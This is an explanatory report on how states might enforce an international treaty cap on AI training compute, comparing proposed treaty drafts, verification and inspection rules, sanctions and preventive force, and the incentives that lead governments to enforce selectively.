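# Enforcing an International Cap on AI Training Compute When the Enforcing States Want Different Things

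## What is an international compute cap, and what would enforcing it involve?

An international compute cap is a treaty rule that forbids training an AI system with more than a set amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have been drafting such rules since 2023. Most want to prevent or at least postpone superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they doubt anyone yet knows how to control it. No government has adopted a cap. Governments that did would have to enforce it themselves, because there is no world police force. Those with the means to enforce it differ in power, alliances, exposure to retaliation and how dangerous they think ASI is.

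### Training compute and FLOP

A developer trains an AI model by running it on very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures hardware speed in operations per second.

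A compute cap limits the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, but not how fast they are performed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of that peak, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in nine or ten months. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that one data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If a single training run could use the whole site at the same 40% rate, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour. A state can therefore comply with a 10²⁴ FLOP cap for years while owning enough chips to exceed it within hours.

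Drafters also have to decide which operations count, because a government accused of breaking an unclear cap could argue that it had complied. Epoch AI's compute figures for models cover the final training run but not the experiments that came before. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, although the company probably used more compute to develop it overall. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement over whether to include post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a finished product) and the compute that a model uses when it is run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a halt to ASI development, proposes a separate, lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which it explains in *Considerations for setting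 the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

### Why regulate computation

More training compute generally produces a more capable model, with occasional surprising leaps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues from this correlation that lawmakers can use the number of training operations to identify the models most likely to be dangerous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds more practical reasons for focusing on compute. Compute is necessary, since the resources used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have doubled about every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large data centres are physical objects. It is also countable, and it is excludable because governments can withhold chips, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy.

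The Board also notes that compute is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. According to Epoch AI, five firms headquartered in the United States (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Concentration makes a cap easier to administer, but it also gives much of the leverage to very few governments. The Board concedes that compute is contested because access to it can be denied, as some countries already do by restricting exports of key hardware.

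Compute is a rough measure of danger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest of MIRI's treaty drafts, cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who stays under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after five years, build a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The draft would therefore restrict research into algorithms as well. Other proposals would review the threshold every year, or every couple of months, and each revision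 would need the agreement of states that may no longer want the same number.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for a different kind of limit, one on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity may track ability more closely than a count of operations does, but measuring it requires access to the model. A government that suspects a rival of secret training will not have that access, though it can at least look for data centres and chip shipments.

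### Where the thresholds lie

Laws have so far used training compute to trigger duties. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly set lower thresholds: 10²¹ from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. Some of these thresholds trigger oversight rather than a ban. Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds. Training runs from 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be prohibited.

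| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | Models between this threshold and the next (estimated FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | – |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | – |
| 10²³ | Bilge | – |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: prohibition; Trager and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; PauseAI | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵), GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵) |
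| 10²⁶ | Biden order (revoked) | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶), Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |

The figures for the two smallest models come from Scher and colleagues. The rest come from Epoch AI, which attaches a confidence level to most of its estimates and labels the one for Claude Opus 4 speculative. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so the largest actual run is probably larger than Grok 4's.

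A prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall well below the compute companies have already used to train models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 21 times as much, and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. But a lower cap is harder to enforce, because more states have developers that could break it. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and their developers included Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia as well as American and Chinese companies.

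### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether a state is keeping the cap. Enforcement is what other states do to stop, punish or deter a violation. Discussions of AI treaties often treat the two as one, perhaps because good verification deters some cheating by itself, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. But after verification finds a violation, other states must still decide to act on it and accept the burden of doing so.

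Even establishing that a developer has exceeded the cap is hard from outside. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from a model's benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a government relying on that estimate would have accused a developer exactly at the cap of using more than four times the limit. Verifiers therefore want access to the hardware, through audits, tamper-resistant logs, monitoring devices on the chips, or challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a site that another state suspects). Experts disagree widely about how hard the devices would be to develop. The Board reports that some estimate two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

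Some chips could enforce the cap directly by blocking unlicensed training jobs. This is attractive because no one would have to decide to punish a violation. But the chips would have to withstand tampering by the government that houses them.

In most cases, the state where the chips are located would be the first to enforce the cap. Article IV of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires a party that discovers a training run above the threshold to report and halt it. If a private company is conducting the run, halting it is ordinary domestic law enforcement. International enforcement becomes necessary when the government refuses to halt the run or is conducting it itself.

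### Four cases an enforcer may face

An enforcing state is one that uses its money, intelligence, trade, chips or armed forces to enforce the cap. It can be in one of four situations, which determine what it has to prove and whether the other side has broken any promise.

If a party to the treaty cheats in secret, the enforcing state has to find the training run and convince others that it is real, often with intelligence it would rather not reveal. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The accused government will presumably deny everything, but it still has a reason to compromise, because it wants to look compliant and may be allowed to stop the run quietly.

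A party may also break the cap openly, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detection does nothing to prevent this. The facts and the breach of obligation are then clear, so the dispute is over whether anyone is willing to act. A government that publicly defies the treaty has probably already taken the usual penalties into account, so mild ones are unlikely to change its behavior.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that never joined breaks no promise by training above the cap, although its system would be just as dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore aim most of their nonproliferation measures, beginning with export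 controls, at non-parties. To those states, this looks more like powerful countries denying a technology to weaker ones than like law enforcement.

Finally, a party may withdraw. If the treaty allows this, the state can leave lawfully and keep the chips and engineers it had as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. With AI the interval could be far shorter. Breakout time, the time between a state's decision to break the cap and its completion of a dangerous training run, depends on how much hardware the state already has. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use under monitoring, and they admit that critics may find the resulting breakout time too short. Scrapping the chips and the factories might extend it to a decade or more, but everybody would give up much more.

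### The instruments and their owners

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and go on, if these failed, to other ways of disrupting the project. Spelled out in rough order of what they cost the state that uses them, the instruments are these:

1. Public accusation. Any government can make one, at the risk of a quarrel and of exposing its sources.
2. Loss of benefits, such as security guarantees or access to shared AI infrastructure. Only the states that provide the benefits can take them away, and a non-party may have none to lose.
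3. Denial of chips and chip-making equipment. This belongs to the few states that host the supply chain, whose companies lose the sales. The United States already does it for its own purposes: on 16 November 2026 it tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
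4. Financial sanctions. These bite when they come from states whose banks and currency the target cannot do without.
5. Sabotage, by cyberattack or by tampering with equipment. It takes a capable intelligence service and invites the same in return.
6. Force. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, includes the destruction of infrastructure among the possible measures. Against a training run that has not yet produced anything dangerous, this would be preventive force, military action against a danger that is expected but not yet imminent.

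The order can vary, because cutting off a large chip customer can cost an exporter more than freezing a small state's bank accounts.

A treaty can create an agency with inspectors and a vote on violations, and it can oblige members to respond. But the agency will own no chip factories, banks or aircraft. Every instrument on the list except accusation therefore belongs to particular owners, who will weigh its use against their other interests. Some of those owners are also the most likely violators. The United States, for example, holds nearly all of these instruments and has the largest AI companies.

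### Where matters stand in late 2026

No treaty limits training compute as of early December 2026, and Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope for now that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Existing commitments are voluntary. In February, 88 countries signed the Delhi Declaration on AI, but Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that twelve reluctant countries, including the United States, joined only after the text described its guidelines as voluntary and non-binding. In September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A former US national-security official writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless.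 But There Is a Path Forward* that nothing in the accord legally compels the signatories to change their behaviour. The same month, 22 political leaders asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI standards, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The two countries have opened their own dialogue, though EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The nearest thing to a limit on training comes from the companies themselves. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, but no other party could hold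 it to that delay.

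## Who would do the enforcing under the proposed treaties?

The proposed treaties differ widely in who detects violations, who decides on the response, who carries it out, and who, if anyone, can block one of those steps. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²² FLOP, assigns these roles in the most detail, over fifteen articles. Oddly, it requires the consent of both the United States and China to inspect a suspected site, but does not require anyone's consent to attack it.

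### The council and its vetoes

Article III of the draft creates two bodies. The Executive Council sets policy, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, receives declarations from the parties and proposes changes to the detailed rules. The council appoints and can recall the technical body's Director-General, and the council's members pay for the arrangement.

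All "proactive" council decisions need consensus, and if the members cannot agree, nothing changes. Each member can also veto any decision by the technical body, which on a plain reading includes an order to pause a training run on the member's own territory. The draft does not define "proactive", but MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as working by "unanimous consensus", so the council presumably also needs consensus to rule that a state has broken the treaty.

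Other parties have little say. The council may invite some of them to join its debates, and any party may recommend an amendment, but the council can ignore it. An amendment takes effect for everyone as soon as the council's members agree on it. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that a small council can respond quickly and that no agreement would be viable without both countries. They would allow the council to grow, though each new member would also have a veto.

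The effect of a veto depends on what happens by default when the parties disagree. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start without written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be physically present at the facility. Selling chip-making equipment from one party to another likewise requires council consensus, so in both cases a single objection makes the controls tighter.

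If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can lower the cap at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The United States or China could therefore restore the old cap alone by withholding approval. As algorithms improve, a cap that one member refuses to lower would constrain less and less.

### How a violation comes to light

Parties have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on their territory, move it into a declared facility and register it with the technical body. They then update the register every 90 days and accept continuous monitoring of how the chips are used. This should catch companies that break the rules at known sites, but it will not catch a government that leaves a site off the register.

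For that, the draft relies on national intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom parties must protect from retaliation and offer asylum. The technical body would not have a self-sufficient intelligence service. Scher and colleagues think creating one would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch one another. The technical body must share everything it learns with the United States and China. Other parties have no equivalent right, and if one raises a complaint, it gets whatever information the council considers appropriate. A state such as Brazil would therefore depend heavily on its own intelligence agencies.

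When intelligence points to a particular site, Article X provides for a challenge inspection. It works like this:

1. A party asks for an inspection, or the council takes up the matter after its own staff have analysed the evidence.
2. The council approves the inspection by consensus.
3. The host state must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
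4. Inspectors acceptable to both the accusing and the accused state carry out the visit, and report to the council only what bears on the treaty.

The council may send at most 20 such inspections a year to any one party, unless it agrees to change the limit.

If China suspected the United States of hiding a data centre, it could request an inspection, but the United States sits on the council and could block it, because no clause makes an accused member abstain. Even if the United States consented, it would have a say over who the inspectors are. China could block an inspection in the same way, and either country could also shield an ally. A party outside the council cannot block an inspection of its own territory, though it can object to individual inspectors. A state that never joined has no duty to admit inspectors.

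Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has nearly the opposite voting rule. Under its Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a state that wants to prevent one has to find allies. The MIRI draft requires a state that wants an inspection to win over everyone on the council, possibly including the suspect.

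### From complaint to ruling

Under Article XI, a party accused by another has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues suspect that even five may be too many. A training run on ten thousand H100s could exceed the cap before the explanation was due.

If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend that parties take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues hope the process will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force, but the draft sets no deadline for the council itself.

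The consensus rule makes a finding against the United States or China close to impossible unless the accused country consents. The two could agree on a finding against any other country and still achieve little, since a call for sanctions works only if individual governments act on it.

### Protective Actions

Article XII lets a single party act against a government or private group, inside or outside the treaty, without a prior council decision. The acting state needs "credible evidence" that the target is working towards ASI in violation of the draft's main prohibitions, or is about to. No clause specifies who judges whether the evidence is credible, so in practice the state that wants to act would decide.

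Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development in breach of the training limits is aimed at ASI, so a government that can show the size of a rival's training run does not have to show what the rival intended to build.

The permitted measures include sabotaging systems by cyberattack, seizing chips and striking AI hardware with military force. Under the draft, these are a last resort, after steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a state can skip those earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the draft does not define. Almost any case could qualify if the suspect has a data centre that can exceed the cap in an hour.

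The acting state's measures must be necessary and proportionate, and it must minimise harm to civilians where practicable. It cannot use the threat of ASI as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Once security permits, it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must end the action when the coalition certifies that the danger is over, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips, or the acting state itself concludes that the threat has gone.

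Other parties, including the target if it belongs to the treaty, promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. Scher and colleagues base the whole article on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, a contested basis for using force against a danger that is not yet imminent.

The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same remedies as for any other violation. This check is much weaker for some states than for others. The United States and China could jointly rule against France for bombing a data centre on poor evidence, but a ruling against the United States for doing the same would apparently need an American vote.

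Scher and colleagues give two reasons for writing this power down when most treaties leave it implicit. They expect a clear threat to deter violations better than a vague one. They also point out that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so the treaty may as well set conditions. Both reasons have some merit. States could still launch preventive attacks if the treaty didn't mention them, and the treaty would then have no rules about civilians or occupation.

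But the draft makes an inspection, the milder step, harder to take than an attack. If the United States vetoes an inspection, China can live with its suspicion, apply pressure of its own, or attack based on the intelligence that the inspection was supposed to check. A false alarm that inspectors could have cleared up in a day might then lead to a strike. The problem comes from the voting rule as well as Article XII, and the drafters could reduce it by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely. However, either country might refuse to sign a treaty that let others order inspections of its most sensitive sites.

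There is also a risk that nobody acts. Under Article XII, a party "may" take Protective Actions, but nothing obliges it to. Article I requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against non-parties, so a government can comply by standing aside. The draft's firmer duties require each party to police its own developers, submit to monitoring, and refuse chips to outsiders unless the technical body authorises the sale. Every party has the same permission to confront a violator, but a small state with no cyber forces and few chips to withhold could do little with it.

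### Leaving the treaty

Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it has to move all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places under council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After it withdraws, it can still be a target of Protective Actions.

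Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these obligations go beyond the precedents they readily found. The clause might work on a government that leaves for unrelated reasons, or one that fears an attack if it keeps its chips. A government that is leaving to build ASI has little reason to give up the hardware first. If it refuses, the other parties would have only the measures they would use against any violator. If the United States or China is the one leaving, it would presumably still have a vote on where its chips go, at least until its withdrawal takes effect. Scher and colleagues mention shared shut-off mechanisms as a stronger safeguard but leave them out of the text.

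### Miotti's treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older and much shorter proposal, leaves most of these roles open. It also starts the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues, who credit the treaty to Miotti and Akash Wasil, list its threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, but that is a lower threshold above which developers would have to show that they follow safety regulations.

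Miotti's ban covers developing, deploying, possessing and using AI systems above the threshold, including systems that already exist. So parties would first have to enforce the withdrawal of products that their own companies sell and their own citizens use. The MIRI draft avoids this by letting people keep using existing models.

Governments would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". They would accept that independent evaluators need to investigate within their borders and negotiate a protocol for this in good faith. If they suspected an individual or a group of developing a highly dangerous system, they would report it to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. That wording fits a rogue company better than a rogue government, although a separate article requires parties to report any suspected non-compliance. The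 treaty does not specify how the Security Council should respond, so the Council would follow its usual rules, which give the United States, China and the three other permanent members a veto.

In the meantime, each party must take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. The most concrete of these is an emergency plan. Every state would have to show in regular tests that it can stop a training run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. This requirement is sensible for a government that wants to comply, since even a willing regulator could be too slow, but it doesn't help against a government that doesn't want to comply.

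The treaty leaves the harder cases to an international agency that does not yet exist. The parties commit to negotiating its creation, and its main purpose would be to ensure effective enforcement. It would also adjust the thresholds, and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that humanity could build superintelligence safely. Miotti sets no deadline for the negotiations and no voting rule for the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which he draws, had the advantage of an existing agency. States had approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, and its inspectors were already at work when the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

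Until the new agency exists, parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty authorises no sanctions or use of force. A party could leave on six months' notice and keep its chips. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two countries had ratified it, even if the United States and China had not. These terms make it easier to sign than the MIRI draft, but mostly because it postpones the provisions that governments would fight over.

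### Leaving it to national regulators

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would leave the technical judgement to AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models. The institutes would set a compute threshold, test models above it at intervals during development, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. Developers could exceed the threshold unless the institutes found the risk unacceptable, in which case the states parties would have to make sure that development paused. The paper's abstract gives the institutes the authority to pause development, but its recommendations leave "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions" with states.

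In practice, one government might both judge a model and enforce the verdict. The most revealing tests need deep access to a model and security clearances, so an institute may only be able to run them on models developed in its own country, and other institutes would have to recognise its results. The American government would then decide whether to halt American models that its own institute had judged. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they name no penalty for a government that lets its company continue after an unfavourable verdict.

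A treaty that depends on mutual recognition must also specify whose verdicts count. A 2025 paper reported that China had no official national institute at the time, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together performed similar functions.

### Using trade as the penalty

The same review cites research by Steven Hoffman and others finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. Scholefield and colleagues name trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives, but the provisions they list for their own treaty include neither.

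Robert Trager and colleagues include trade restrictions in their proposal. According to the review, an International AI Organisation would certify states that comply with agreed standards. To keep their certificates, states would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would similarly prevent states without a certified system of AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

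Under these designs, the treaty specifies in advance what other members must restrict when a state loses its certificate, so they do not have to negotiate a response. A member that keeps trading with that state risks losing its own certificate, which is an incentive to take part that the MIRI draft lacks. However, someone still has to revoke the certificate, and doing that to a major economy would be a political decision whatever the rules said. The threat is also weakest against states that can make what they need at home.

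### Blocking the run in advance

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their buyers that would prevent training above a threshold. The paper divides enforcement into proactive and reactive kinds, using tax as an analogy. An employer enforces proactively by withholding income tax before paying wages, and the tax office enforces reactively by collecting arrears when an audit finds an underpayment. For compute, proactive enforcement includes identity checks on customers, licences for chips, and limits on FLOP built into the hardware. Reactive enforcement includes seizing illicit chips and fining data centres.

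Deadlock between governments helps a violator when enforcement relies on fines and seizures, but it can help preserve the cap under a licensing system, because a chip without a licence does not run. The MIRI draft already applies this principle to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where either inspector can withhold approval. A licensing scheme could extend it to the chips themselves.

It would not remove the need for a willing government, though. A state that has decided to break the cap will not fine its own data centre, and it may be able to disable hardware limits or make unrestricted chips of its own. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware ones, are not ready for use, and they do not assume that the political will exists. They argue that technical limits, chip tracking and legal controls have to work together, but different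 states would control different measures.

In the last column of the table, blocking includes refusing to act as well as casting a formal veto.

| Proposal | Who finds a violation | Who decides on the response | Who acts | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, monitors at declared sites, challenge inspectors | The United States and China by consensus, or any party for itself under Article XII | Individual parties | The United States or China can block inspections, rulings and later censure. Nobody can veto a Protective Action in advance |
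| Miotti | Governments, and later an agency | Each government, and the UN Security Council in cases that reach it | Each government | Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto its response. A government can also fail to police itself |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI Safety Institutes, cloud companies that report their customers' use, inspectors | AI Safety Institutes judge the risk | The government with authority over the developer | That government, by letting the run continue |
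| Trager and colleagues | An international certifying body | The certifying body, by refusing a certificate | Certified states, through trade restrictions | Certified states that keep trading with the violator |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Auditors, inspectors, supply-chain reviews | Regulators, largely in advance through licences and caps | Regulators, and chips with built-in limits | The government that houses the chips, by not enforcing the rules or by tampering with the hardware |

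## Why would states bound by the same cap enforce it differently?

Most of the treaty drafts allow a state that finds a violation to act but seldom require it to. Each government will therefore weigh what it would gain by acting against what it would lose, and two governments that signed the same text can reach opposite conclusions. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in trade, pollution and arms control.

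### A decision rule

A small inequality helps to keep the considerations apart. A state enforces the cap when

D × L + B > C

D is how much the state's action would lower the probability that the violation succeeds. L is what the state expects to lose if the violation succeeds. B is the state's private gain from weakening the violator, whether or not the violation was dangerous. B is negative when the violator is an ally. C is what the state would lose by acting, including through retaliation.

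The numbers below are invented to show how the terms interact. Suppose a sanction would cut the violation's chance of success by ten percentage points, so D is 0.1. A sceptical government puts its expected loss at 10, a worried one at 100 and a convinced one at 1,000. A government gains 8 from weakening a rival and loses 8 from weakening an ally. It loses 5 by imposing the sanction, or 50 if the violator has nuclear weapons.

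| Government | Violator | D × L | B | D × L + B | C | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried (L = 100) | Rival | 10 | 8 | 18 | 5 | Yes |
| Worried | Ally | 10 | −8 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Worried | Nuclear-armed rival | 10 | 8 | 18 | 50 | No |
| Sceptical (L = 10) | Rival | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Sceptical | Ally | 1 | −8 | −7 | 5 | No |
| Convinced (L = 1,000) | Rival | 100 | 8 | 108 | 5 | Yes |
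| Convinced | Ally | 100 | −8 | 92 | 5 | Yes |
| Convinced | Nuclear-armed rival | 100 | 8 | 108 | 50 | Yes |

A government worried about breaches of the cap punishes its rival and spares its ally for the same offence. This selective enforcement doesn't require bad faith. The government would like its ally to stop, but not enough to accept the losses that stopping it would bring.

The sceptical government makes the same choices for a worse reason, which is to weaken the rival. It values that more than it minds the harm the sanction does to itself, so it would use the treaty as a pretext to act even if it thought the training run harmless. An outside observer could not tell the two governments apart by their targets, and the rival will probably assume that both want to weaken it.

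The worried government does not enforce the cap against its rival, because the rival has nuclear weapons. If most governments were merely worried, the cap would therefore bind mainly states that were both unfriendly and weak. Only the convinced government enforces it against everyone. With these numbers, a government enforces the cap against an ally once L passes 130, and against a nuclear-armed rival once L passes 420.

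The rule greatly simplifies how governments decide. It treats a government as one decision-maker, though its trade ministry and its generals may disagree. It also applies to each violation separately, though a state might punish a minor breach to discourage the next.

### Free-riding

Stopping a dangerous training run benefits everyone, including governments that did nothing to help. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why groups often fail to provide such benefits even when every member wants them.

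Suppose ten governments would each lose 100 if a violation succeeded, and any one of them could spend 20 to lower the chance of that by 10 percentage points. This would reduce each government's expected loss by 10, for a total benefit of 100, five times the cost. But the government that acted would spend 20 and gain only 10 itself, so none of them acts.

D also depends on what other states do. If a large power is going to act anyway, a smaller state may add so little that its own D is close to zero. Each state can then sincerely support the cap while waiting for another to enforce it.

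Olson thought that small groups do better at securing shared benefits, because one member may value the benefit enough to provide it alone. The others then leave most of the burden to that member, which he described as the exploitation of the great by the small. A compute cap would have few potential enforcers, since few states have the important enforcement tools. This reduces free-riding, but it also means that one state's refusal can leave a large gap in enforcement.

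Olson argues that large groups need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties for individual members that depend on whether they contribute. Rivalry with the violator can be one such incentive. If one of the ten governments would gain 12 from weakening the violator, its total gain rises to 22 and it acts, which also benefits the other nine. The private motive that makes enforcement selective may therefore also be why any enforcement happens. The trade certificates that Trager and colleagues propose would be a less partisan incentive, because they would work the same way whoever the violator was.

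### Rivals and relative gains

Two powers can both gain from stopping a violation and still fail to cooperate, if one of them minds the other gaining more. Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A partner that gets further ahead today may use its advantage as an enemy later. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose that stopping a violation brings two powers 10 each in safety, but one pays 6 for it and the other pays 1. Their payoffs are 4 and 9. If k is 0.5, the power that pays more still comes out ahead, with a utility of 1.5. If k is 1, its utility is −1, and it refuses to take part in something that would have made it safer.

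Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this concern about relative gains is strongest when only two states matter and fades quickly as more states of similar size become involved. In a larger group, a state that turns down a good bargain to hold back one competitor may fall behind several others. Frontier AI has two leading powers, so it is close to the two-state case, where Snidal agreed that relative gains could prevent cooperation. Having more AI powers would ease the problem but give the enforcers more potential violators to watch.

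### Allies and clients

The nuclear record only partly supports the table's assumption that governments go easy on their friends. Kroenig (2014), in *Force or Friendship?*, tested two explanations of how great powers responded to nuclear proliferation between 1945 and 2000. The first was that they oppose it more among enemies than among friends. The second was that they oppose it wherever they can project military power, because a nuclear-armed country limits what their forces can do there. Both had some support, but the second explained the responses significantly better.

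A great power might lose its influence over an ally that built ASI. If keeping that influence were worth 4, B would rise from −8 to −4, and the worried government in the table would act after all, by 6 to 5. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) point out in *The End of Inhibition?* that the United States has coerced allies as well as adversaries to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Reputation is another reason to discipline a friend. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found that Washington kept pressing useful partners over their nuclear programmes, partly to keep the wider regime credible (discussed in Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). Macdonald accepts that Washington went further than people often think, but suspects it would have pressed harder if those partners had been less valuable. The negative B therefore seems to be real, but smaller than a simple division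 into friends and enemies suggests.

Great powers can also make it easier for each other to restrain their clients. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons. Each had seen an ally become harder to manage after it got the bomb. Neither wanted to restrain its own side while the other took advantage, so they colluded, which also let them share the burden. Coe and Vaynman find support in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They add that coercion was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily, which left few to coerce.

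Under a similar arrangement for compute, the United States would restrain its allies and China would restrain its partners. Governments are reluctant to punish an ally partly because they fear the other camp will benefit. If mutual restraint raised B from −8 to −2, the worried government's total would be 8 and it would act.

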